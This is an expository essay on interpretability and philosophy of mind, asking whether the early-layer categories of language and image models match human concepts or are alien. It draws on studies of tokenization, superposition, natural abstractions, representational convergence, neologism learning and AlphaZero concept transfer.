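Image transformers start from pixels. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) studied four image transformers with the same 12-block design but different training. One learned to assign human labels to photographs, and another, CLIP, learned to match images with text. The other two were trained without labels. DINO learned to give consistent outputs for altered versions of an image, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts.

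The study used a quarter of the training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, the researchers averaged the activations for a block of 16 neighbouring patches, compressed the results to at most 50 dimensions and looked for dense clusters. Like the clustering of Llama and Qwen by Specht and colleagues, this method can leave points unassigned, and it allows a concept to have any shape, including a curve like the one that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

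Models with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations, although human labels might be expected to make a network's categories more human. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a network shown a photograph of a beagle gives 30% probability to a wrong class, the loss is the same whether that class is "terrier" or "fire engine". The network has to separate the 1,000 classes, but the loss doesn't directly reward it for placing dog breeds near each other in its representations.

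The finding is about differences in training, so it doesn't show whether early image layers are more or less human than later ones. But it is a reason not to assume that a network's final layers are its most human ones just because people wrote the labels it has to produce.

### Symbols and pixels

Early layers need not play the same role in chess and vision, because the networks receive different inputs. The chess network receives the board as a string of characters, with a letter for each piece, so the pieces are already separated from the background and classified before the first layer. The kind of image transformer that Vielhaben's team studied receives patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch from a beagle's back may be plain brown and look like part of a sofa, so the network has to combine many patches before it can group dogs together.

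The language models discussed earlier that read text as images allow a more controlled comparison. Both they and token-based models process human language, but grammar is harder to decode from the early layers of the image-based language models. The form of the input therefore probably explains much of the difference.

The concepts in early layers are therefore not always human-like. Human categories should be easy to find there if people have already built them into the input, as they have with chess pieces and, less neatly, with words. Agreement with human judgements in a language model's early layers is also less impressive for this reason, since some of it comes from the vocabulary and the tokenizer.

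A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same network to choose chess moves, one from the usual string of letters and the other from a picture of the board. If early layers naturally develop human concepts, knight outposts should be about equally easy to detect from the early layers of both networks. If the input explains the chess result, detection accuracy in the picture-trained network should start near chance and improve with depth.

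## Theoretical arguments for and against a mismatch with human categories

Some reasons to expect a model's categories to differ from ours, or to agree with them, are more general than the form of the input. People usually mention these reasons in passing, so the table states four arguments for a mismatch, each as premises and a conclusion. The last column gives the part of the network where the strangest categories should appear if that argument is right.

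| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Strangest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Training rewards only better predictions of the next token. People draw distinctions in order to communicate. | The model draws different distinctions. | Mostly later layers |
| Tokens | The first layers work on tokens. Many tokens are not units in any speaker's language. | The first categories contain units that people don't have. | The bottom |
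| Superposition | A model can store more features than it has dimensions. A human vocabulary is limited. | The model draws more and finer distinctions than people have words for. | Any layer |
| Capability | Human concepts suit human abilities. Training can take a model beyond these. | The model replaces human concepts with better ones. | The top, in very capable models |

### Distinctions that predict the next token

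The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Telling two words apart lowers the loss only if different text tends to follow them. Suppose "aunt" and "uncle" are equally common, and the next pronoun is either "she" or "he", with "she" appearing 90% of the time after "aunt" and 10% after "uncle". A model that treats the two words alike can do no better than giving each pronoun 50%, for an average loss of 0.69, while a model that separates them can reach 0.33.

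Training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing aunts from uncles. If English text continues the same way after mentions of a mother's sister and a father's sister, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing them, even though Swedish has separate words for the two.

The objective can also reward distinctions that nobody would draw in conversation. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* mentions neurons in GPT-2 XL that activate when a particular token, such as "from", is likely to come next. Such a neuron might group "far", "suffered" and "tried to stop him", which have little meaning in common. But textbooks for learners of English list words that take "from", so the category is easy to express. The argument therefore gives us a reason to expect unfamiliar categories, but not categories that people can't put into words.

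Categories like "from is likely next" also depend on context, so we would expect most of them in later layers. Training adjusts the early layers only through their effect on later computation, which favours distinctions that help with many predictions, such as the one between aunt and uncle. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that these can include distinctions missing from every list of word classes.

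### Units that no speaker has

The second argument's premise is true, since no English speaker treats "ort" as a unit. But its conclusion applies only until the model has joined the tokens into words, which took just a few layers in many of the models that Busigin and Pinter tested. If tokens cause the strangeness, it should be greatest at the embeddings and then fall quickly. BERT's clusters of words that contain "ome" or "ace" fit this prediction, since they become steadily rarer with depth.

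Tokenization also makes some of the model's units more human. Infants must work out where words begin and end in continuous speech, while a tokenizer usually gives the model common words whole. The argument for a mismatch should therefore apply mainly to rare words, names and languages with few entries in the vocabulary. The results for Turkish in Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this, because inflection was much harder to read from the embeddings than from layer 7 of 28.

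A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one with a tokenizer that splits words only between meaningful parts. If the argument is right, the categories in the second model's embeddings should match human ones better than those in the first model's, and this advantage should mostly disappear once the first model has combined its tokens into words.

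### Room for more distinctions than words

Simple arithmetic supports the premise about superposition. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. If we gave a million features random directions in that space, there would be about 500 billion pairs, and fewer than a hundred would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. A model therefore has space for many more distinctions than the tens of thousands of words most people know.

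However, people can express distinctions that they have no single word for. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered two-word combinations, and even if most are nonsense, the rest far outnumber the words in the dictionary. The annotators of BERT's clusters had no trouble describing a group of decimal numbers used as percentages. Such a distinction divides a human category without crossing its boundaries, so it is "alien" only in the sense that the dictionary has no word for it.

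Models can also combine features, which makes it hard to count their distinctions. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colours and three for shapes. A large sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine features, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Its dictionary would be longer and look more detailed, but the model's distinctions would be the same.

In the early layers, the model has to use overlapping directions (superposition) to represent its input. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 vocabulary tokens, or 31 for every embedding dimension. But these features stand for individual tokens, which are among the easiest features to name. Superposition in the early layers therefore mainly makes categories harder to read, and gives little reason to think that the categories themselves are strange.

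### Beyond human concepts

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument from capability. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes it as a curve of interpretability against capability. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. With more capability, the concepts become clearer. Hubinger's example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is both more advanced and more interpretable than AlexNet. Olah expects models past roughly human-level performance to use "crisp but now quite alien concepts".

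The curve describes whole models, so predicting what happens in particular layers requires another premise, such as that a model builds its most advanced concepts late because it has to identify the words first. If so, the early layers of a very capable model should still contain familiar categories, while the later ones become stranger. A good test would be to compare the same human word classes with the early layers of several generations of models.

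The curve also has two regions where models are hard to interpret, and only the second involves alien concepts. GPT-2 XL is a weak model from 2019, so it would belong in the first. If Olah is right, the strange neurons that Pichat's team found in its first two layers are more likely to represent confused concepts than superhuman ones.

There was little evidence for the curve itself. In a review below Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan objected that the concepts in image classifiers look close to human ones, though it is hard to be confident of this without knowing how the network constructs them. Images generated to activate a single neuron as strongly as possible can look bizarre, which suggests that people don't fully understand what the neuron represents. He also pointed out that understandable concepts can be hard to recover. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to recover human concepts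 from the wiring of a brain.

Olah's view of alien concepts is fairly optimistic. When a reader asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he said it seemed to need abstractions that human players don't have, though he called this wild speculation. He hoped people could understand these abstractions with effort, and expected this to take more effort as models moved along the curve. "Alien" would then be a matter of degree, and at least at first, the concepts would be ones that people could express but had not yet interpreted.

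### People wrote the text

The simplest argument for convergence is that people choose their words partly according to their categories, and a model that predicts those words well has to track whatever influences the choice, so it will represent human categories. For example, "she" tends to follow "aunt" because writers think of aunts as women. This reasoning also answers much of the argument from the objective, because the tokens a model learns to predict are mostly records of people communicating.

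The second premise is too strong. A model could memorize which pronouns follow each word without forming a general category of words for women, although a shared category would usually take up less of its limited capacity.

Text also contains patterns that don't come from the writer's concepts, such as web page templates and line widths. Writers also produce some patterns without noticing them. English speakers say "big red bus" and hardly ever "red big bus", but few could state the rule that size comes before colour. A model that predicts the order well may need categories of adjectives that come from human usage but that most speakers have never named.

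This argument leads to the clearest prediction about early layers. If simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to reveal lexical fields and grammar, human categories should already be present in the embeddings. The results from Shani's team fit this prediction well.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict agreement even if no person had written the training data. It makes three claims:

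- For most systems, a small summary contains everything about the system that matters far away. To predict what a hot gas does to its surroundings, we need its temperature but not the position of each molecule.
- The concepts that people use in everyday life are summaries of this kind.
- Many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem related to the third claim. In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Alice's variable is called natural if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable (mediation) and either observation alone is enough to work out the variable (redundancy).

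Grammatical number can meet both conditions. Let X₁ be "this", "that", "these" or "those", and let X₂ be "dog", "cat", "dogs" or "cats". Suppose speakers first choose singular or plural, then independently choose each word to match. Either word alone is enough to determine whether the phrase is singular or plural, so number is redundant. Once we know the number, the first word gives no further information about the second, so number also mediates.

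The theorem shows that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable determines it, provided Bob's also explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. We can work out singular and plural from Bob's concepts, however strange they are, because both words carry the information about number and anything that fully explains what the words share must include it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural variables have this guarantee.

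The result still holds approximately when there are exceptions. If one noun in ten is "sheep", which is singular half the time, the noun leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about grammatical number. By the theorem, Bob's variable then leaves at most 0.2 bits, out of the one bit that grammatical number contains.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for early layers. Bob can use the first word itself as his variable, since it trivially explains everything that the two words share. Number is a function of "these", so the theorem holds even if Bob has never grouped "these" with "those". Much the same is true of an early layer that stores the identity of each token. The theorem, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that the layer sorts words by the category.

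The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same pieces. If a person reads "northeastern" as one word and a model receives it in four pieces, they don't meet this assumption, though they could agree on larger pieces, such as the two halves of a sentence. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but people and language models probably don't.

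Wentworth and Lorell suggest a reason for models to use natural variables as steps in their computations. A system that can pass on only limited information should use the smallest variable that explains the connection, which is a natural variable. This expectation is informal and not part of their proof, and the limit may matter least in early layers because they can still carry the whole token.

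A common objection to the hypothesis is that human cultures have developed different concepts, and some had no concept of zero. A defender can reply that needs and interests determine which natural concepts a group uses, but not which ones are available. That makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any difference between two category systems could be due to different interests. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's work, separates the general claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of them. The general claim could be true even if the mathematics doesn't describe real models well.

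### Do models converge on the same representations?

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different neural networks form similar features and circuits, a claim known as universality. Their examples came from image networks, where curve detectors appear in several architectures. However, the number of shared features found depends on the method, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn largely different sets of features.

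In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. To conclude that models will share human categories, we must also assume that people have converged towards the same model of the world.

The evidence for convergence depends on how we measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores can increase simply because networks get wider or deeper. To correct for this, they shuffle the items so that the two models no longer correspond, and find the threshold γ that chance rarely exceeds. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score s becomes

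calibrated score = max(0, s − γ) / (1 − γ).

Suppose two small models have a raw similarity of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60, and two large ones have 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75. The raw score increases with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Items' close neighbours still became more similar across models, but the distances between items did not. This weaker convergence allows models to have different broad categories. For example, "aunts" could be the nearest neighbour of "aunt" in two models, while one groups the pair with "uncle" and the other with "lake".

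The debate about whether models converge in overall geometry isn't over. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this convergence can seem to disappear because of how researchers calibrate a maximum taken over many layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger's team compared measures that differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models.

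Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same items. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their inputs in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers. If so, early layers would be the most promising place to look for universal categories.

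The raw similarity score of 0.875 is less impressive than it looks. In the same study, models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained models were (0.612), so high similarity doesn't require learned categories. The study's version of CKA also gives high scores to unrelated data when there are many dimensions. If each model assigned independent random lists of p numbers to n items, the expected score would be about p / (n + p), which is 0.79 for 800 items and 3,000 dimensions. The baseline for real activations could be quite different, because they are much less evenly spread than random numbers.

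Similarity at the embeddings was 0.000, which Usama and Chang attribute to different tokenizers. But they measured only the last token of each prompt. If all the prompts for a model ended with the same token, such as a colon, its embedding would be identical for all 800 problems, leaving no variation to compare. The zero may therefore not be evidence either way about whether models have similar embeddings.

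### A shared geometry of concepts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) avoid several of these problems by comparing the same words in the same contexts, using a less biased version of CKA, and calibrating against chance. They studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they put about 300 words into prompts such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of [word]". For most of the model pairs they show, similarity at matching relative depths stayed above 0.7 throughout the network, dropping modestly near the end.

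A control experiment randomly reassigned the words to different contexts. Models agreed more with the real contexts at every depth, and the difference grew in deeper layers. This suggests that agreement in early layers depends more on the words themselves and less on their context.

However, models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. They could all place "cow" closer to "tractor" than to "horse", for example, and nearly everyone would disagree. The 23 models are also not independent. Mistral AI made three of them by shrinking a larger model and training the results to imitate it, and the six Pythia models were trained on exactly the same text in the same order. Usama and Chang cite work in which overlapping training data makes models more similar. The shared geometry could therefore come from shared text, which would support the argument that people wrote the data more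 than it would support a Platonic reality.

Hu and colleagues also measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the context changed, and compared this with human ratings of how concrete the words are. "Carpet" is very concrete, for example, and "belief" is very abstract. A quarter of the way through four models, more concrete words tended to move in directions closer to the average, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.41. Activations near the end of the early layers are therefore somewhat related to a distinction that people recognize, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the ranks.

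The study can't test the argument from tokens because Hu and colleagues averaged the pieces of split words. They also started from a list of English words, so they could test whether models arrange familiar concepts in the same way, but not whether models share categories that people lack.

### Is there a complete list of categories?

Arguments on both sides often assume that a model has a definite set of categories, which either match ours or don't. For sparse features, this assumption depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that activations consist entirely of features that each correspond to a direction in activation space and have a clear meaning of their own. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe what the model computes. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that some properties correspond to directions in activation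 space.

The strong form is doubtful because it is unclear what should count as one feature. "Dog" could be a single concept or a combination of "greyhound", "beagle" and every other breed. Larger dictionaries divide categories further and, in the extreme case, have one feature for every example.

Some features may also not stand for anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. If a model contains similar variables, the texts that activate them may not be enough to explain them, as with the features for addition on a circle. A feature's meaning can also depend on where the model uses it, so a feature that carries grammatical number in one computation might look much more specific in the texts that activate it most strongly.

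Finally, a system can contain knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program might choose one move over another because it has searched through millions of continuations. Its choice reflects real knowledge about the position, but there may be no activation anywhere in the program that stands for the reason the move is better. Similarly, people say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus" without having a rule in mind.

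If the strong hypothesis is false, we can't calculate what percentage of a model's categories are human. Pierucci and colleagues' definition of alien distinctions, M \ H, has the same problem if the set M has no definite members. We can still ask whether a model distinguishes singular from plural, and whether its predictions depend on that distinction.

The hypothesis is most plausible in early layers, where many features correspond to a token or a word ending and the model has done little computation. Even there, some knowledge could be stored only in the weights. For example, a model might combine "un" correctly with hundreds of adjectives without having a feature for negative prefixes. A list of its features would then omit a human category that the model follows in practice, and could omit an alien one for the same reason.

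## Whether an uninterpreted category is alien or only unnamed

Suppose researchers find a category in layer 2 that appears in every training run and affects the model's predictions, but nobody has a name for it. Whether it is alien depends on what makes a concept human. Under Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human if even one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

The set of human concepts changes over time. A hundred years ago "smartphone" wasn't a human concept, and now children learn it. Freiesleben thinks people 100,000 years ago probably had rich hunting concepts that nobody understands any more, so humans can also lose concepts. An unnamed category in a network stops being alien when the first person learns it, even though the network hasn't changed.

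Learning a concept takes more than hearing about it. Someone who has learned "metro" can judge fairly well whether an unfamiliar railway is a metro. A child has learned addition if she can solve problems she hasn't seen before, though she might only be able to add positive numbers.

Freiesleben sets similar conditions for networks. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Most of the word categories in early layers have passed only the first test.

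His own evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. A network trained for one task often needs little extra training for a related one, so it must have learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so it also relies on something people don't. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but finds only weak evidence that single units represent them. One well-known study counted a unit as matching a concept if the overlap between the image region that activated it and the region people had labelled was just 4% of their combined area.

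Freiesleben guesses that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. One of his examples is the texture typical of sweaters, which helps a classifier but which people mostly ignore when they identify clothes. But a knitter could probably describe that texture in detail, so by his own definition it may well be a human concept. Even if his guess is right about the concepts people use for a particular task, it may be weak evidence about concepts that nobody has.

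### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He assumed that having concepts goes with having a language, so a wholly alien set of concepts would belong to a language we couldn't translate. But we recognize something as a language by interpreting it, which means matching sentences to the circumstances in which speakers hold them true. If we can't do this for any sentences, we have no reason to think the speakers are saying anything.

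If we can translate most of what a speaker says, the remaining differences are ambiguous. When the speaker applies a word we translate as "fish" to whales, the word might have a broader meaning than ours, or the speaker might wrongly believe whales are fish. Davidson thought nothing could clearly show that the speaker's concepts differ from ours in such cases.

Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 that Davidson's argument makes what there is to understand depend on what we can understand. If everyone had the mind of a nine-year-old for life, they could never grasp general relativity, and the argument would lead them to conclude that there was nothing to grasp. We can't rule out being in the same position relative to some other mind.

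Davidson's argument also fits early layers poorly. A cluster of tokens isn't a sentence that anyone holds true, and researchers can list its members and measure its effects without translating it. They could therefore have good evidence that a category exists before they knew how to put it into words.

### Quine on rival translations

W. V. Quine raised a different problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because a rabbit never appears without its parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether it is the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "same", and could keep either reading by translating that word to suit it. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers are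 disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because two dictionaries can rebuild the activation for "short" equally well even if only one has a separate "starts with S" feature. If Quine's conclusion carries over, there may be no fact about which features the model really has. A feature that looks alien could then be an awkward description of something another dictionary describes simply.

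Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only described the normal situation in science. Several theories always fit the available data, and physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about electrons. His objection seems particularly strong for networks, because researchers can intervene on them as well as watch their behaviour. For example, they can remove the direction for "starts with S" and check whether the model can still identify the first letter of "short". Some rival descriptions would fit the results of every such test, but probably far fewer than fit a list of examples.

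### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined a category that is easy to state but seems unnatural. An object is "grue" if people examine it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones people first examine after that date will be blue.

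We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need one to define "green", so mentioning a date doesn't disqualify "grue". Goodman instead favored "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using it to make predictions.

By Freiesleben's definition, "grue" is a human concept, since philosophers have discussed it for some 70 years. A category can therefore be thoroughly unnatural without being alien. A language model could have a similar category, such as "glural" nouns, which are plural and among the first 4,000 tokens of a text, or singular and after that point. In a study that used only short excerpts, a feature for glural nouns would look exactly like one for plural nouns. Some of the character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku were a milder real case, since their exact rule hardly ever showed in ordinary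 text.

A problem with Goodman's answer is that whether a category counts as good depends on the history of a language. "Electron" supported successful predictions when the word was new, so a category that only a network has used could also be good.

Quine instead credited people with an innate sense of similarity, which would favour green over grue. Freiesleben points out that if networks arrive at our categories just by learning to predict, the categories may come from the task rather than from anything innate. Language models are a poor test of this because they learn from text that people wrote. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better test because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network.

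### Cappelen and Dever on alien content

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) defend the possibility that Davidson denied. In their example, an AI system searches medical records, weather patterns and traffic data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. These may have something in common that no human category captures.

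There are two possible replies to followers of Quine and Davidson. First, we might recognize that a system is sorting objects even if none of our categories sort them the same way. Second, methods of interpretation that look for beliefs, desires or rational action may not work on AI systems, which might have none of these.

The lifespan example is fairly mild, because we know the system is classifying things. We might learn its category from examples or find a similar one of our own. Cappelen and Dever contrast this with a system that makes maps and keeps changing its conventions until people no longer recognize the results as maps. Groups of tokens in early layers are like the lifespan example, since researchers at least know what the model is sorting.

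To deal with alien content, we could look for a concept of ours that is similar, captures part of it or plays the same role. We could also adopt the alien concept ourselves, but that takes more than giving it a name. If we defined "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", we still wouldn't know what the feature is. By Freiesleben's standard, calling a category "feature 4,102" doesn't make it a human concept either if nobody can recognize a new instance without running the model.

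The hardest question for Cappelen and Dever is why an alien content should count as a content at all. They raise it with a character, Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer that we should consider what we use contents for, such as assessing whether actions are rational.

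This brings back part of Davidson's argument. If the states of an AI system do the same job as our concepts, we can use that job to start interpreting them, but otherwise we need some other reason to treat the system differently from the rock. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, argues that the outputs of current language models have no meaning under a theory that Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021. Eklund, who also discusses Cappelen and Dever's work, separately asks how the meanings in an AI system's language would relate to ours, assuming the system does use language.

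Research on early layers can mostly avoid this dispute. Experiments can determine, without a theory of meaning, whether a category affects a model's predictions and whether people can learn it.

### Teaching a model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and proposes inventing words for them. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google.

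They add a word to the model's vocabulary and initially give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". Each training question ends with a request like "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word. They pair each question with an answer that shows the intended concept and one that the model would normally give. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so that the model comes to favour the first answer. The main experiments each use 700 questions, with three sampled answers per question.

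The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They either ask for synonyms or put a dozen open questions to it and have a stronger model summarize the responses. In the plug-in test, they replace the new word with its synonym or description and measure how much of the effect remains:

gap closed = (score with description − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score).

Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and were surprised when Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. It also shortened answers from the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to four. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

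The table gives the gap closed for the seven simple concepts in the main experiments.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

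The descriptions often work nearly as well as the words themselves, even though the training contained no definitions. But a description can pass the test without being right. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply often with a randomly chosen word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but they are unlike most wrong answers.

Some of the strange synonyms probably come from the starting embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms, which closed at most 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", which closed between 27% and 57%. Researchers could test how much of this effect reflects a hidden synonym by plugging in random adjectives and measuring how much they shorten the answers.

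The experiment gives an example of a familiar category with an unfamiliar label, since "lack" is a strange word for the ordinary concept of brevity. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that directly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may describe the training answers better than the researchers' own label did.

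People may find a category easy to explain even when the model can't explain it. The new word for "use the word 'like' a lot" reliably produced that behaviour, which anyone can understand, yet the model's long description closed only 32% of the gap. According to the blog post, researchers don't yet know when these self-descriptions work.

The researchers also trained a word for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. This concept is simple to define but was harder for people to apply, because a person couldn't reliably recognize such an answer by reading it. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

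### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

Hewitt and colleagues mostly chose concepts that people already had, while Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lacked.

AlphaZero considers possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the network's activations at each step. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

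v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the better and worse continuations. Of the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute size, which favours a direction with few nonzero entries. Such a direction may stand for something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve.

The next test was whether a machine could learn each candidate concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

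Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They solved puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a label or an explanation. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
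| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts is at least 0.32. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly than with the published standard error.

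The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for counterintuitive moves in puzzles from AlphaZero. The researchers mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. When they trained a machine student, practice on a concept worked better than practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with people would have made the grandmasters' result more convincing.

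If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to use them before anyone could define them. One player called a plan useful but "not natural". The researchers acknowledged that it wasn't clear exactly what two puzzles for one concept had in common. In explaining that concept, they mention exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, both familiar ideas to chess players. The unfamiliar part seems to be how AlphaZero combines these ideas and when it applies them.

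### A version for early layers

The AlphaZero concepts came from layers 19 and 23, near the network's output, and the new words for Gemma described whole answers, so neither experiment tests the categories in early layers. A similar test of those categories would be easy to run because it wouldn't require grandmasters.

Researchers could take a layer-2 feature that has no accepted description, appears in a second training run and affects the language model's predictions. Volunteers would study 40 tokens in context, half of which activate the feature, and then sort 40 new ones by whether they activate it. A volunteer who guessed would get 27 or more right only about one time in 50. The new tokens must be different words so that volunteers can't succeed by memorizing the first set.

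Two controls would show what the scores mean. Volunteers should be unable to extend a random group of equally common tokens to new words, but should easily extend a familiar category such as plural nouns. Those who succeed with the uninterpreted category could then write a description of it for people who haven't seen the examples. If those people can also sort new tokens, then people can explain the category to each other as well as use it.

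Researchers could also use the new-word method. They would train an embedding on questions such as "Is 'vanilla' a ~ word?", ask the model to define the new word, and check whether the definition helps people or another model sort new tokens. A good definition would suggest that the category was only unnamed, but a poor one would be weak evidence that it was alien, since later layers might answer the questions without using the category from layer 2.

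### Degrees of unfamiliarity

These tests suggest replacing the choice between human and alien with four degrees:

| Degree | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Use an existing term | Plural nouns |
| Describable in a phrase | Explain the category so that others can sort new cases | Decimal numbers used as percentages |
| Learnable from examples | Sort new cases without being able to state the rule | Possibly some of AlphaZero's chess concepts |
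| Usable only by machine | Fail to sort new cases, even after training | No established case in early layers |

The second degree needs a limit, because a long enough list can describe any finite category. A useful description must be much shorter than the list of members and also cover new members. "Sweet foods, alcohol and tobacco, and European countries" might meet this standard for much of neuron 113 in GPT-2 XL, even though it describes three categories.

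The degrees also don't form a perfect order. People can define "answers that Gemini finds more probable", for example, but can't pick them out by reading. And a category can move up the table once someone explains the mechanism behind it, as with the odd-looking sets of numbers from addition on a circle.

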